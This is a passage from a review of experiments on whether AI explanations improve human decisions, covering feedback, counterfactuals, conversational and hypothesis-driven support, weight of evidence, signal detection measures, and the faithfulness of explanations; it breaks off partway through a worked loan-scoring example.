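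The tasks differ too. A credit model's feature scores are separate from its recommendation, but when someone asks a chatbot for help with an essay or a diagnosis, the reasons it gives may be much of what helps them. Explanations could therefore be more useful with generative AI. The p-value is weak evidence for this because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics one at a time without correcting for multiple tests. They describe the results as exploratory and say that the analysis does not establish causes.

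### Whether people find out if they were right

Some of the disappointing results may be due to how researchers run their experiments. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told the right answer after each decision.

People who received explanations but no feedback did worse, by 0.31, than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Those who received both did better by 0.3, though the uncertainty interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues reason that an explanation draws attention to certain features of a case, and people then learn from feedback when those features signal a mistake. For example, a loan officer might discover that the model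 is usually wrong when it relies heavily on a recent change of job.

None of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those 10 papers may account for the difference. It would also be hard to give a loan officer this kind of feedback. A borrower may take years to repay or default, and the bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

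### Shapes and arguments

Explanations can have quite different effects in different tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or text written by a language model.

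| | Alone | After the answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. They may have been reluctant to change their minds a third time, but a second study avoided this problem by putting 100 students in separate groups, and its result was similar. Students working without the AI scored 24.6 per cent. Four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a text explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. These groups scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences among them.

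The third study used logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Cohen and colleagues chose ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly, and divided 80 students into four groups, all of which had AI.

| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
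| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over the answer alone. The AI was right on six questions out of ten, so 16 of those points came from students agreeing more often with its right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from students correcting more of its wrong ones (0.4 × 20). The gain therefore did not come simply from trusting the AI more. These students were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

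The study had only 20 students in each group, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the effect. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, and at least one is probably a mistake. But the gap is far larger than any of Haag's averages, which raises the question of why explanations worked here and not with the puzzles.

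One possible reason is that a logic question and its explanation are both in words. A student can read the argument and look for the faulty step, but has to translate a verbal explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. Another possible reason is that the explanations differed in quality, because the two tasks used different language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained the puzzles, had trouble counting shapes, and the researchers had to give it the numbers for some puzzles. The study can't separate these possibilities.

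### Stories that raise reliance

A fluent explanation does not always help, even when the whole task is in words and numbers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people used facts about a person to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw a narrative explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word to encourage people to read it.

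Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive texts would make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. People followed the AI more often when they saw a narrative, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral version. Extreme persuasion worked less well, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, and it made them slower to decide.

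People followed the AI more often without becoming more accurate, even though it was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. In a later, exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people also followed its wrong predictions more often, and that this increase was at least as large as the increase for its right ones. Even an equal increase would produce a small benefit that is hard to detect. If people followed the AI 5 percentage points more often whether it was right or wrong, their overall accuracy would rise by 3.5 points from the cases it got right and fall by 1.5 from the others, a net gain of 2 points.

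Participants in this experiment learned after every decision whether they had been right. According to Berger and colleagues, this feedback should have made explanations more useful. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, but feedback alone is evidently not enough.

### When a person can check an explanation

To catch an AI's mistake, a person needs knowledge that the AI lacks or did not use. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a theorem. For a case *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the true answer and *g*(*x*) the model's answer, so the model is wrong when *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*). Methods such as LIME calculate an explanation from *g* alone.

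Such an explanation can help people learn how the model behaves. But once they have seen the model's answer, the explanation can't help them find the true answer or spot an error unless they know something about the task. This is because the explanation contains no information about *f* beyond what the model already contains, and the theorem assumes that the model's answer is the best it can give. Someone with no other knowledge should therefore follow the model's answer.

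Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who has to sort texts by topic but knows no human language. If the model labels a text "sports" and highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sports, but it still cannot judge whether the text is about sports.

At the other extreme, a person who already knows the right answer can see the model's error without an explanation. Explanations are therefore most likely to help people who don't know the answer but can recognise a bad reason. For example, a student who can't solve one of the law-school questions may still notice a gap in an argument. Explanations are less likely to help someone predict whether a student will pass, because one can tell a plausible story for either outcome.

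According to Chen and colleagues, people can recognise a bad reason when they know that a feature is irrelevant or that it should count in the other direction. For example, a loan officer might see that the model penalised a gap in employment and know that the applicant was on parental leave.

But people's knowledge can also mislead them. In a collection of real and fake hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This was a useful clue, because all the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city but not the street or neighbourhood. A sensible person might still overrule the model because the reason looks silly. An explanation can teach people such patterns only if they don't dismiss it first. Chen and colleagues suggest also showing people how often the model is right when it relies on that word.

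To see how people use their own knowledge when an AI advises them, Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted people's incomes or guessed their professions from short biographies. Participants overruled the AI because they had a strong view of the answer, disagreed with how the AI had used a feature, or thought AI handles that kind of case badly. One participant, who knew that some truck drivers earn a lot, ignored a prediction that contradicted this.

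Each participant saw two kinds of explanation. With LIME's feature scores, they relied too much on the AI's wrong predictions and did no better than they had alone. One complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". Participants outperformed both the AI and their own unaided performance when they saw two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

The theorem suggests that the examples might help because, unlike LIME's scores, they include true answers and so contain information about *f*. If the model was wrong about a very similar person, even someone who knows little about incomes has a reason to doubt its prediction. This is only a possible explanation, since Haag found no reliable advantage for examples across studies. The experiment was also small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and nobody saw the AI's predictions without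 an explanation.

People who know enough to check an explanation may not do so. Valerie Chen and colleagues cite research by Helena Vasconcelos and others, who found that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. People are tempted to accept the answer when checking the explanation would take as long as solving the problem.

### Experiments with professionals

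Doctors and loan officers have the kind of knowledge the theorem requires, so they might benefit more from explanations than lay people do. They might also need explanations less, because they can often judge a case without help.

In 2025, Angus Nicolson and colleagues tested whether explanations helped ten sonographers estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The sonographers' average error was 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate. Adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant improvement, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it. As in most experiments with lay people, most of the benefit came from the model's answer. Ten participants are too few to rule out a useful effect of explanations, or to show what distinguished the people who benefited from those who didn't.

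Studies with professionals also tend to lack the comparison groups needed to make their results informative. Bogani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with expertise in dermatology could correct the features that a model had detected in an image. The experiment had no group that worked without AI and no group that saw only the model's answer, so it can't show whether the features helped.

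Experience also matters among professionals. Valerie Chen and colleagues report that a study of child welfare caseworkers found that less experienced staff followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior staff did more checks of their own. Explanations might therefore help a bank's experienced loan officers but do little for its new ones, who seem to need more help, and an average across all staff would not show this difference.

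Results from lay people may not apply to professionals. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, but the 2024 meta-analysis had found no significant difference between types of participant. Neither result is specific to explanations.

### What an explanation is worth

Jessica Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations by how much they improve a specific decision. The idea comes from decision theory, in which information is valuable only if it could lead someone to act differently. If *u* is the payoff from taking action *a* when the truth is *y*, the value of an explanation *e* to someone who already knows the case *x* and the model's answer *ŷ* is

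E[max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *y*) | *x*, *ŷ*, *e*)] − E[max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *y*) | *x*, *ŷ*)]

The first term is the best average payoff with the explanation, and the second is the best average payoff without it.

Suppose a bank earns £1,000 if a borrower repays and loses £5,000 if the borrower defaults (all figures are invented). The loan officer should approve a loan only if the probability of repayment is above five in six, or about 83 per cent. After seeing the model's answer, the officer puts the probability at 80 per cent and would refuse. Now suppose an explanation is equally likely to raise that estimate to 95 per cent or lower it to 65. At 95 per cent, the officer approves the loan and the bank makes £700 on average (0.95 × £1,000 − 0.05 × £5,000). At 65 per cent, the officer still refuses and the bank makes nothing. The explanation is therefore worth £350 on average. An explanation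 that could only move the estimate to 82 or 78 per cent would be worth nothing, because the officer would refuse either way.

This calculation assumes an officer who uses information perfectly. Real officers may do worse with an explanation than without it, so researchers still have to run experiments. The calculation gives them an upper limit to compare the results with. If that limit is close to zero, redesigning the screen won't help.

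The number of correct answers can also be a poor measure of an explanation's value. In the example, a bad loan costs five times as much as a good one earns. An explanation that prevented a few bad loans could therefore be valuable even if the officer also refused as many additional good ones, leaving the total number of mistakes unchanged. The 2024 meta-analysis makes a similar point about medicine, where involving people may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

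Hullman and colleagues also argue, as Berger and colleagues summarise it, that many experiments on AI advice don't give participants enough information to work out the best response. Participants who haven't been told how often the AI is right, or how serious each kind of mistake is, can't know when to overrule it. Researchers may then blame people for using AI badly when the experiment didn't give them the information they needed.

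One objection to judging explanations by whether they improve decisions is that people also want them for other purposes. Chacha Chen and colleagues note that a loan applicant may want to appeal, and an auditor wants to know whether the model obeys the law. People can also learn from explanations, as many users of the Merlin bird app hoped to. However, Haag had to leave out experiments in which people saw the explanation after one task and used what they had learned in the next.

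A defender of the decision-based view can reply that these purposes involve decisions too. The applicant decides whether to appeal, and the birder identifies the next bird without the app. Researchers could measure whether explanations lead to more successful appeals or fewer hopeless ones, and whether people still do better once they stop using the AI. They would need different participants and longer experiments than the ones in these meta-analyses. Nearly all of those experiments measure how well someone does a task with the AI's help.

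The reply works less well for legal rights. A customer has the right to an explanation under the CJEU's ruling even if she never appeals, and the company can't withhold it on the grounds that an explanation would not have improved the original decision.

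## Experiments on AI explanations modelled on human ones

Miller predicted in his review that lay people would find AI explanations more useful if they resembled the ones people give each other. Researchers have since built several of his findings into AI systems and tested them, usually one at a time. Miller has changed his mind about part of his advice, and the kind of support he now recommends has also had its first trials.

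### Counterfactuals that people like

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which found that only 21 per cent included any test with users. They ran their own user test with 127 people and an invented phone app called SafeLimit. The app judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving from five features: units drunk, time spent drinking, weight, gender, and whether their stomach was full.

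Participants first guessed the app's answer for 40 drinkers. After each guess they saw the right answer, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation. One group got counterfactual explanations (John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4). The other got causal explanations (John is over the limit because he drank 4 units). Everyone then guessed the answers for 40 new drinkers without feedback.

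The researchers expected counterfactuals to work best. In earlier eye-tracking research, people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both what had happened and the alternative, while people who heard a causal statement looked only at pictures of what had happened.

| | Counterfactuals | Causes | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (total score) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
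| Trust (total score) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who got counterfactual explanations were far more satisfied and trusting than people who got causal ones, but only 2 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were significantly more accurate than people who got no explanation. No group did very well, given that random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

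The low ratings for causal explanations make sense if, as Hilton argued, listeners want to hear something they don't already know. The number of units was already on the screen, while the counterfactual added that 3 units would have kept John under the limit. The two explanations therefore differed in content as well as form, and a causal explanation that included the same fact might have been just as popular.

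In all three groups, people found gender and stomach fullness easier to judge than units, weight or time, and they improved with practice only on the first two. Counterfactuals about loans usually concern quantities such as income and debt, the kind people found harder. Warren and colleagues suggest turning quantities into categories, for example by telling an applicant to move from a "bad" credit score to a "good" one, but they did not test this.

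*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four more experiments, using SafeLimit and a second app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The second app had the same cases under unfamiliar labels, such as "PNEC rating" in place of stomach fullness. In the first experiment, 177 people again rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causes, but again were no better at predicting the app's answers with them.

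In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that each new case described themselves, and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time people who had seen counterfactuals made better decisions overall than people who had seen causes. They chose to go ahead about 15 percentage points more often when it was safe, but also about 8 points more often when it was unsafe. Counterfactuals seem to have made people bolder, which is an improvement only if staying off the road unnecessarily is as bad as driving over the limit.

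Celar and Byrne suggest instead that the pattern arises because an explanation has more influence when it mentions the bad outcome, which counterfactuals do when the actual outcome was good.

In the last two experiments, the app was always wrong, and people neither preferred counterfactuals nor benefited from them. This was true even for the chemicals, where they were unlikely to notice the errors, so the preference for counterfactuals may be less dependable than the earlier results suggest.

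### Explanations cut down for the reader

People explaining something to each other pick out a few causes. LIME also gives a short list, but it keeps whatever had the most effect on the model, whether or not that means anything to the reader. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tried to fix this in a task where people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its answer and highlighted the ten words LIME had scored highest, which sometimes included "this" and "to". In the selective version, a second, much simpler model predicted which of these words a reader would consider relevant and turned the others grey.

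In the first study, with 118 people, those who saw selective explanations first supplied the data to train their own version of this second model. They looked at ten sample reviews and either named the words that mattered to them or said whether they agreed with the AI's highlights. Neither method improved accuracy. People who named words came up with only 11 different ones on average, compared with 52 for those who reacted to highlights. The first group mostly named words of praise, and their models then greyed out useful words such as "best".

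The second study had 161 new participants and one model for everyone, trained on the majority opinion of people who had reacted to highlights in the first study. It gave a much better result, but only for some of the participants:

| Randomly drawn reviews | All highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |

Two other groups judged the same 20 reviews as in the first study, and selection did not improve their decisions. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the reviews, because two or so of them had caused most of the mistakes in the first study. They may be right, but the experiment needs repeating because selection helped with only one set of reviews. With both sets, participants felt they understood the AI better when explanations were selective, so this feeling did not depend on whether their decisions had improved.

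The gain would also be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, whereas it normally got about 85 per cent right. If people behaved the same way with the normal mix, their accuracy would rise from roughly 88 to 91 per cent.

The improvement may not have come from making explanations more selective, as human ones are. When the AI was wrong, greying out words raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer from 36 to 44 per cent. A theorem by Chacha Chen and colleagues implies that LIME's scores alone cannot reveal an error to someone who knows nothing about the task, but the selective version added other people's knowledge of which words matter in a review. A group that saw the same number of words greyed out at random would have shown whether a shorter explanation helps by itself.

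Lai and colleagues tested only one basis for selection, relevance to the task. They propose two others that follow the psychology more closely. Explanations could show abnormal features to developers looking for bugs, and changeable features to people who were refused a loan. They kept the grey words visible because deleting them would have hidden part of what the model had used.

### Letting people ask questions

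Miller complained that most XAI systems don't let users ask follow-up questions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built one that does. Their 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could explore explanations of the advice on a dashboard, while others could get them in a chat. The researchers used the question bank by Liao and colleagues to match questions to methods:

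| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does a given feature affect creditworthiness in general? | A chart of the model's output as that feature varies |
| Which features mattered most for this applicant? | SHAP scores |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction? | A counterfactual explanation |
| What would the model predict for a different applicant? | The new prediction |
| Which steps led to this prediction? | A path through a decision tree |

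The chat produced somewhat better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, although He and colleagues describe the gains as limited. People over-relied on the AI with both. Over-reliance was worse with the version of the chat closest to a human conversation, in which people phrased their own questions and a large language model wrote fluent replies. He and colleagues suspect that an illusion of explanatory depth led people to overestimate the system.

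This result is discouraging for the idea that conversation corrects misunderstandings. Walton's examination, in which the explainer checks whether the listener has understood, might have helped, but in this design only the listener asked questions.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that the timing, tone and history of a conversation help make an explanation work, but that researchers still treat conversation as only a way to deliver it. In one of their scenarios, a student makes the same kind of algebra mistake three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. A human tutor would have noticed that she was misreading the problem and tried something else.

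Their paper describes scenarios but includes no trial. One scenario also shows how their proposal could go wrong. A travel assistant tells David that it recommended a destination because he had mentioned a child and a love of the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those facts affected the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to construct a reason afterwards. A system that remembers more about its users could produce more convincing reasons of this kind.

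### Bluster and Prudence

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller asked readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what you should do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but never picks one for you.

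Only three people in an audience of more than 100 told Miller that they would prefer Bluster, but he argues that most explainable AI works like Bluster. He calls this *recommendation-driven* support, because the system gives an answer and then justifies it. Methods that make people wait for the recommendation still work this way.

The show of hands is weak evidence that Prudence would help people decide, because the audience was only judging a description of two friends. Miller expects his alternative to require more mental effort and to be less popular with users.

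Miller's better argument concerns contrastive explanation, which he had done more than anyone to promote in AI. When a user asks "why P rather than Q?", P is always the machine's own answer. The reply gives the evidence for P and against Q, and leaves out any evidence against P or for Q. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant will repay, but the model predicts default. A contrastive explanation tells the officer why the model did not predict repayment, but the officer also needs to know what supports repayment. Miller therefore describes this use of contrastive explanation as persuasion.

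Prudence would show the officer both sides. Miller calls this kind of help *hypothesis-driven* support, or *evaluative AI*, and bases it on research into how people make sense of a situation. According to the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, experts use intuition to arrive at a few likely explanations, or frames. They then test each frame against data, and use the frame to decide which data to look for. In a study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph, those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

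In evaluative AI, a doctor tries to work out why the patient has these symptoms, rather than why the AI made its diagnosis, as in ordinary XAI. Miller sketches a system for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against.

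Miller limits his proposal for evaluative AI to decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to consider the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions that are trivial, very frequent or made on a large scale. Evaluative AI would therefore be a poor fit for a bank that handles thousands of small loans a day. It also does little for a refused applicant, who isn't choosing between hypotheses. Miller still makes some use of contrast, since a system can give the evidence for one hypothesis rather than another without favouring either.

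### The weight of evidence

Building such a system requires a measure of how strongly each feature counts for or against a hypothesis. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses the *weight of evidence*, which the statistician I. J. Good had studied decades earlier.

It follows from Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x*:

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*x*)

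P(not *h* | *x*) = P(*x* | not *h*) P(not *h*) / P(*x*)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(*x*) and leaves the odds of *h*:

P(*h* | *x*) / P(not *h* | *x*) = [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)] × [P(*h*) / P(not *h*)]

The odds after seeing the feature are therefore the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio, which compares how common the feature is when *h* is true with how common it is when *h* is false. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that ratio:

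woe(*h* | *x*) = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the feature makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the weights of several features can be added.

Suppose a loan officer is judging whether an applicant will default, and 25 per cent of such borrowers do (all figures are invented). The odds of default are 0.25 to 0.75, or 1 to 3. The applicant missed a payment last year, as did 60 per cent of borrowers who defaulted and 20 per cent of those who repaid. The ratio of these two rates is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and its natural logarithm is +1.10. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises them to 1 to 1, so the probability of default is now 50 per cent.

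She has also been in the same job for ten years, which is true of 10 per cent of defaulters and 40 per cent of the others. That ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, with a weight of −1.39. The odds of default fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. The two weights add up to −0.29, so the two facts together make default slightly less likely than it was at the start.

A recommendation would show the officer only "approve". The weights show that one fact counts strongly against the applicant and another counts slightly more strongly in her favour. If the officer knows that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, it should not count, and removing its weight lowers the probability of default to about 8 per cent.

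Adding the weights is valid only if the features are independent of each other among defaulters and among non-defaulters. People who stay in one job for ten years probably also tend to stay at one address, so a system that added a weight for each would count much of the same evidence twice.

### House prices without a recommendation

Le and colleagues tested this approach on 302 people. Each participant looked at 12 houses and divided 100 points between a low, medium and high price, according to how likely each seemed. They could see six features of the house, such as its age and location, and one of three kinds of support:

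- *Recommendation:* the AI's answer and the weights of evidence for that answer.
- *Explanation only:* the same weights, without being told which answer they were about.
- *Hypothesis-driven:* the weights for all three prices, with no recommendation.

| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
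| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how likely people thought an answer was to be right and whether it was, so lower is better. A confident wrong answer raises the score more than a doubtful one. In the two groups without a recommendation, "over-reliance" means choosing the same wrong answer as the hidden model.

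Comparing the middle group with the other two separates two effects. Hiding the recommendation reduced over-reliance by about 20 points, whether or not people saw evidence for every price. Also showing evidence for every price reduced under-reliance from 41 to 24 per cent. Hypothesis-driven support had the best Brier score of the three and took no longer, although the improvement over recommendations was small.

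The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any method that makes people less likely to follow the model. Compared with recommendations, hypothesis-driven support prevented about 21 over-reliance errors for every 100 houses the model got wrong, but added about 7 under-reliance errors for every 100 it got right. If those rates stayed the same, recommendations would lead to more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who avoids the model's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

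A second experiment asked 95 other people to explain their choices in writing. Those with hypothesis-driven support mentioned the evidence more often than the others, and they noticed when the evidence supported two prices about equally. But for one house, the evidence was all in favour of a medium price and strongly against a high one, and everyone chose medium even though the price was high.

This failure is built into the method. When the prices are equally common, as they were in the data, the model's answer is the price with the most evidence in its favour, so anyone who reads the weights carefully can work out the hidden recommendation. The participants trusted the model's evidence instead of its answer, and when that evidence was misleading, only knowledge of house prices from outside the system could have prevented the error.

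### The same accuracy with different mistakes

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for effects that accuracy doesn't capture. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. One group had no AI, and another could explore evidence but got no recommendation. The other three groups got recommendations, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives.

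Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. This roughly fits the house-price experiment, whose error rates imply that the two kinds of support would work about equally well with a model that is right 70 per cent of the time. People with hypothesis-driven support took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those with only a recommendation.

The groups differed in the mistakes they made, which Benk and Miller measured with signal detection theory. This theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of puzzles with the theme in which someone says it is there. Let *F* be the false-alarm rate, the share of puzzles without the theme in which they say the same. Then:

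*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that Z(0.5) = 0 and Z(0.8) = 0.84. A higher *d′*, or *sensitivity*, means someone is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. The *criterion*, *c*, measures how much evidence they require before saying yes. It is zero if they are equally prone to both mistakes, positive if they say yes reluctantly, and negative if they say it readily.

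Suppose two investigators each check 100 fraudulent loan applications and 100 honest ones (again, the figures are invented).

| | Investigator A | Investigator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| *d′* | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69 |
| *c* | −½ (0.84 − 0.84) = 0 | −½ (1.28 − 0.41) = −0.43 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 10 |
| Honest applicants accused | 20 | 34 |
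| Overall accuracy | 80% | 78% |

The two are almost equally accurate and equally good at recognising fraud. But B needs less evidence to accuse someone, and accuses 14 more honest people. Measuring only accuracy would not reveal this difference. The same analysis fits the drink-driving experiment, in which people who had seen counterfactuals were more willing to drive whether or not it was safe.

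Compared with having no AI, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, and a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives lowered it by 0.21. Hypothesis-driven support lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Among people who got recommendations alone or with explanations, the criterion also fell from the first ten puzzles to the last ten.

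A lower criterion, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, isn't always worse. The estimated baseline was 1.16, which means that people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. A drop of 0.34 would still leave them more reluctant than neutral, so the recommendations may have corrected some excessive caution. Whether that is good depends on how much harm false alarms and misses do. A lower criterion could lead to more false accusations in a fraud investigation or fewer missed tumours in a cancer clinic.

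The advantage of hypothesis-driven support is also uncertain. Its estimated drop of 0.09 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true drop could be as large as the 0.19 estimated for recommendations alone.

The paper says that experts are as susceptible to the bias as novices, but its "experts" were lay participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle. Although they were better at detecting themes, their knowledge did not predict their criterion. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how a fraud investigator or a radiologist would respond to a recommendation.

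### Two minutes to treat an injured child

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, recruited 35 doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems. In 12 simulated emergencies based on real cases, the clinicians decided whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They listened to a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to answer.

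In some cases they had no AI. In others, a screen summarised the patient's condition as the report went on and highlighted abnormal findings. In the rest, the same summary ended with recommendations, 75 per cent of which were correct.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Summary against no AI | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Summary and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |
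| Summary and recommendation against summary | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) |

An odds ratio of 1.80 means the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high. Only the version with recommendations clearly beat having no AI. This seems to count against evaluative AI, but only weakly, because the two versions with AI did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations helped.

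Other details make it doubtful that the recommendations caused the improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. If they had been following the recommendations, the wrong ones should have made them less accurate. One emergency doctor described a different benefit, saying that a conflicting recommendation "forces me to stop and think" even if it is wrong.

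Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the AI's recommendations and twelve said they had ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of overruling the AI, and a surgical resident thought junior doctors would find it harder to do so.

The experiment only partly tested Miller's proposal. In earlier interviews, Mastrianni and colleagues had shown doctors a design that separated evidence for an intervention from evidence against it. Several doctors preferred another that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time, which the final screen followed. Clinicians therefore saw a summary of the patient and had to work out for themselves which decision each fact supported. They also had about two minutes, while Miller had proposed evaluative AI for people with time to explore their options.

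A skin clinic would suit Miller's proposal better, and a tool for one already exists. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a web application in which a doctor uploads a photo of a lesion, selects one of seven diagnoses, and sees which parts of the image count for and against it. Its model classified images about as well as a standard neural network. One of the tool's two versions labels the evidence only as "Feature 1" to "Feature 8", so the doctor has to work out what each feature is from example images. No doctors had tested either version when the paper appeared.

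## Tests on the models: whether a convincing explanation is a true one

An explanation designed around what people accept may persuade them without describing the model. This is the most serious objection to human-centred XAI. Asking people which explanation they prefer can't resolve it, because they rarely know how the model reached its output.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what the model did, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. Researchers often confuse the two. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

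They argue that people's opinions should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. In their example, a program highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights never showed what the model had used.

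Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that testing explanations on people could make the explanations less faithful to the models over time. Users who misunderstand how a model works may rate an explanation more highly because it matches their mistake. Journals and conferences then publish the methods with the best ratings, other researchers copy them, and the field's explanations gradually come to confirm what people already believe.

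### A postcode and an income

Suppose a bank's model uses only two facts about an applicant (the model is invented). Income counts as 1 if it is at least £45,000 and 0 if it is lower. Postcode counts as 1 in some areas and 0 in others. The model calculates

score = 1 × income + 4 × postcode

and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant who earns £30,000 and lives in the wrong area scores 0.

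| What changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | refused |
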